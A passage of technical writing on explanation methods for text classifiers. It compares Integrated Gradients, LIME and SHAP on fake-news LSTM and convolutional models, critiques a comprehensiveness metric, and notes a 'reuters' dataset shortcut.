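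A gradient method produces a list of numbers for each word, one for each element of its embedding, which the researcher has to reduce to a single score. The most successful versions treated the list as a vector and took its length, which, like an attention weight, is never negative. Averaging the numbers keeps a sign but did much worse. For BERT on the sentence pairs, gradient × input had a mean score across the properties of 0.796 with lengths and 0.364 with averages. Adding up the products for each word, as in the saliency formula from Bastings and Filippova, would give the same ranking as averaging, so it wouldn't solve the problem for a researcher who needs signed scores.

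In *Trust Oriented Explainable AI for Fake News Detection*, Siwek, Stankowski and Stodolski (2026) tested Integrated Gradients, LIME and SHAP on two fake-news classifiers, an LSTM and a convolutional network. SHAP estimates an item's Shapley value, which is the average change in the output when the item is added to the input, taken over every order in which the items could be added. In the invented example, the article is always present and the comment part of the score is zero before any comment is added. The Shapley values of the three comments are then −0.06, 1.37 and −0.96, which add up to the comments' total of 0.35. Comment 1 has half the attention weight, but it barely affects the score and pushes it slightly away from "false".

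The table gives their results. The flip column is the average number of top-ranked tokens they had to remove to change the label.

| Classifier and method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Tokens to flip | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, Integrated Gradients | 0.014 | 0.503 | 9.9 | 24.3 |
| LSTM, LIME | 0.007 | 0.508 | 9.7 | 4.4 |
| LSTM, SHAP | 0.086 | 0.491 | 9.5 | 4.7 |
| Convolutional, Integrated Gradients | 0.287 | 0.201 | 4.8 | 0.2 |
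| Convolutional, LIME | 0.173 | 0.226 | 5.0 | 0.7 |
| Convolutional, SHAP | 0.127 | 0.399 | 4.9 | 1.3 |

SHAP did best on the LSTM and Integrated Gradients on the convolutional network, so the choice of method depends on the classifier. Siwek and colleagues warn against comparing scores between the two classifiers. They also acknowledge that replacing words with a padding symbol can create unnatural texts and distort the results, especially for the LSTM.

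The comprehensiveness figures have a further problem, because Siwek and colleagues define the score using the probability of "true" for every article, whichever label the classifier predicted. Suppose removing the top words lowers that probability from 0.98 to 0.48 for one article and raises it from 0.02 to 0.52 for another. The explanation did equally well both times, but the scores are 0.5 and −0.5, which average to zero. If the researchers applied this formula to articles with both labels, the very low values for the LSTM may partly reflect this cancellation. The number of tokens needed to flip a label doesn't have this problem, and by that measure the three methods are nearly equal on each classifier.

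Their dataset also contains an obvious shortcut. All the true articles come from Reuters, and the fake ones come from sites that PolitiFact or Wikipedia had flagged as unreliable. One article they display includes a notice that Reuters has not edited the statements in it. A classifier could learn to label an article true whenever it finds the word "reuters", and a faithful explanation would then highlight that word. Fact-checkers would probably rate such an explanation poorly, but a developer could delete the word and rerun the classifier to see whether the label depended on it.
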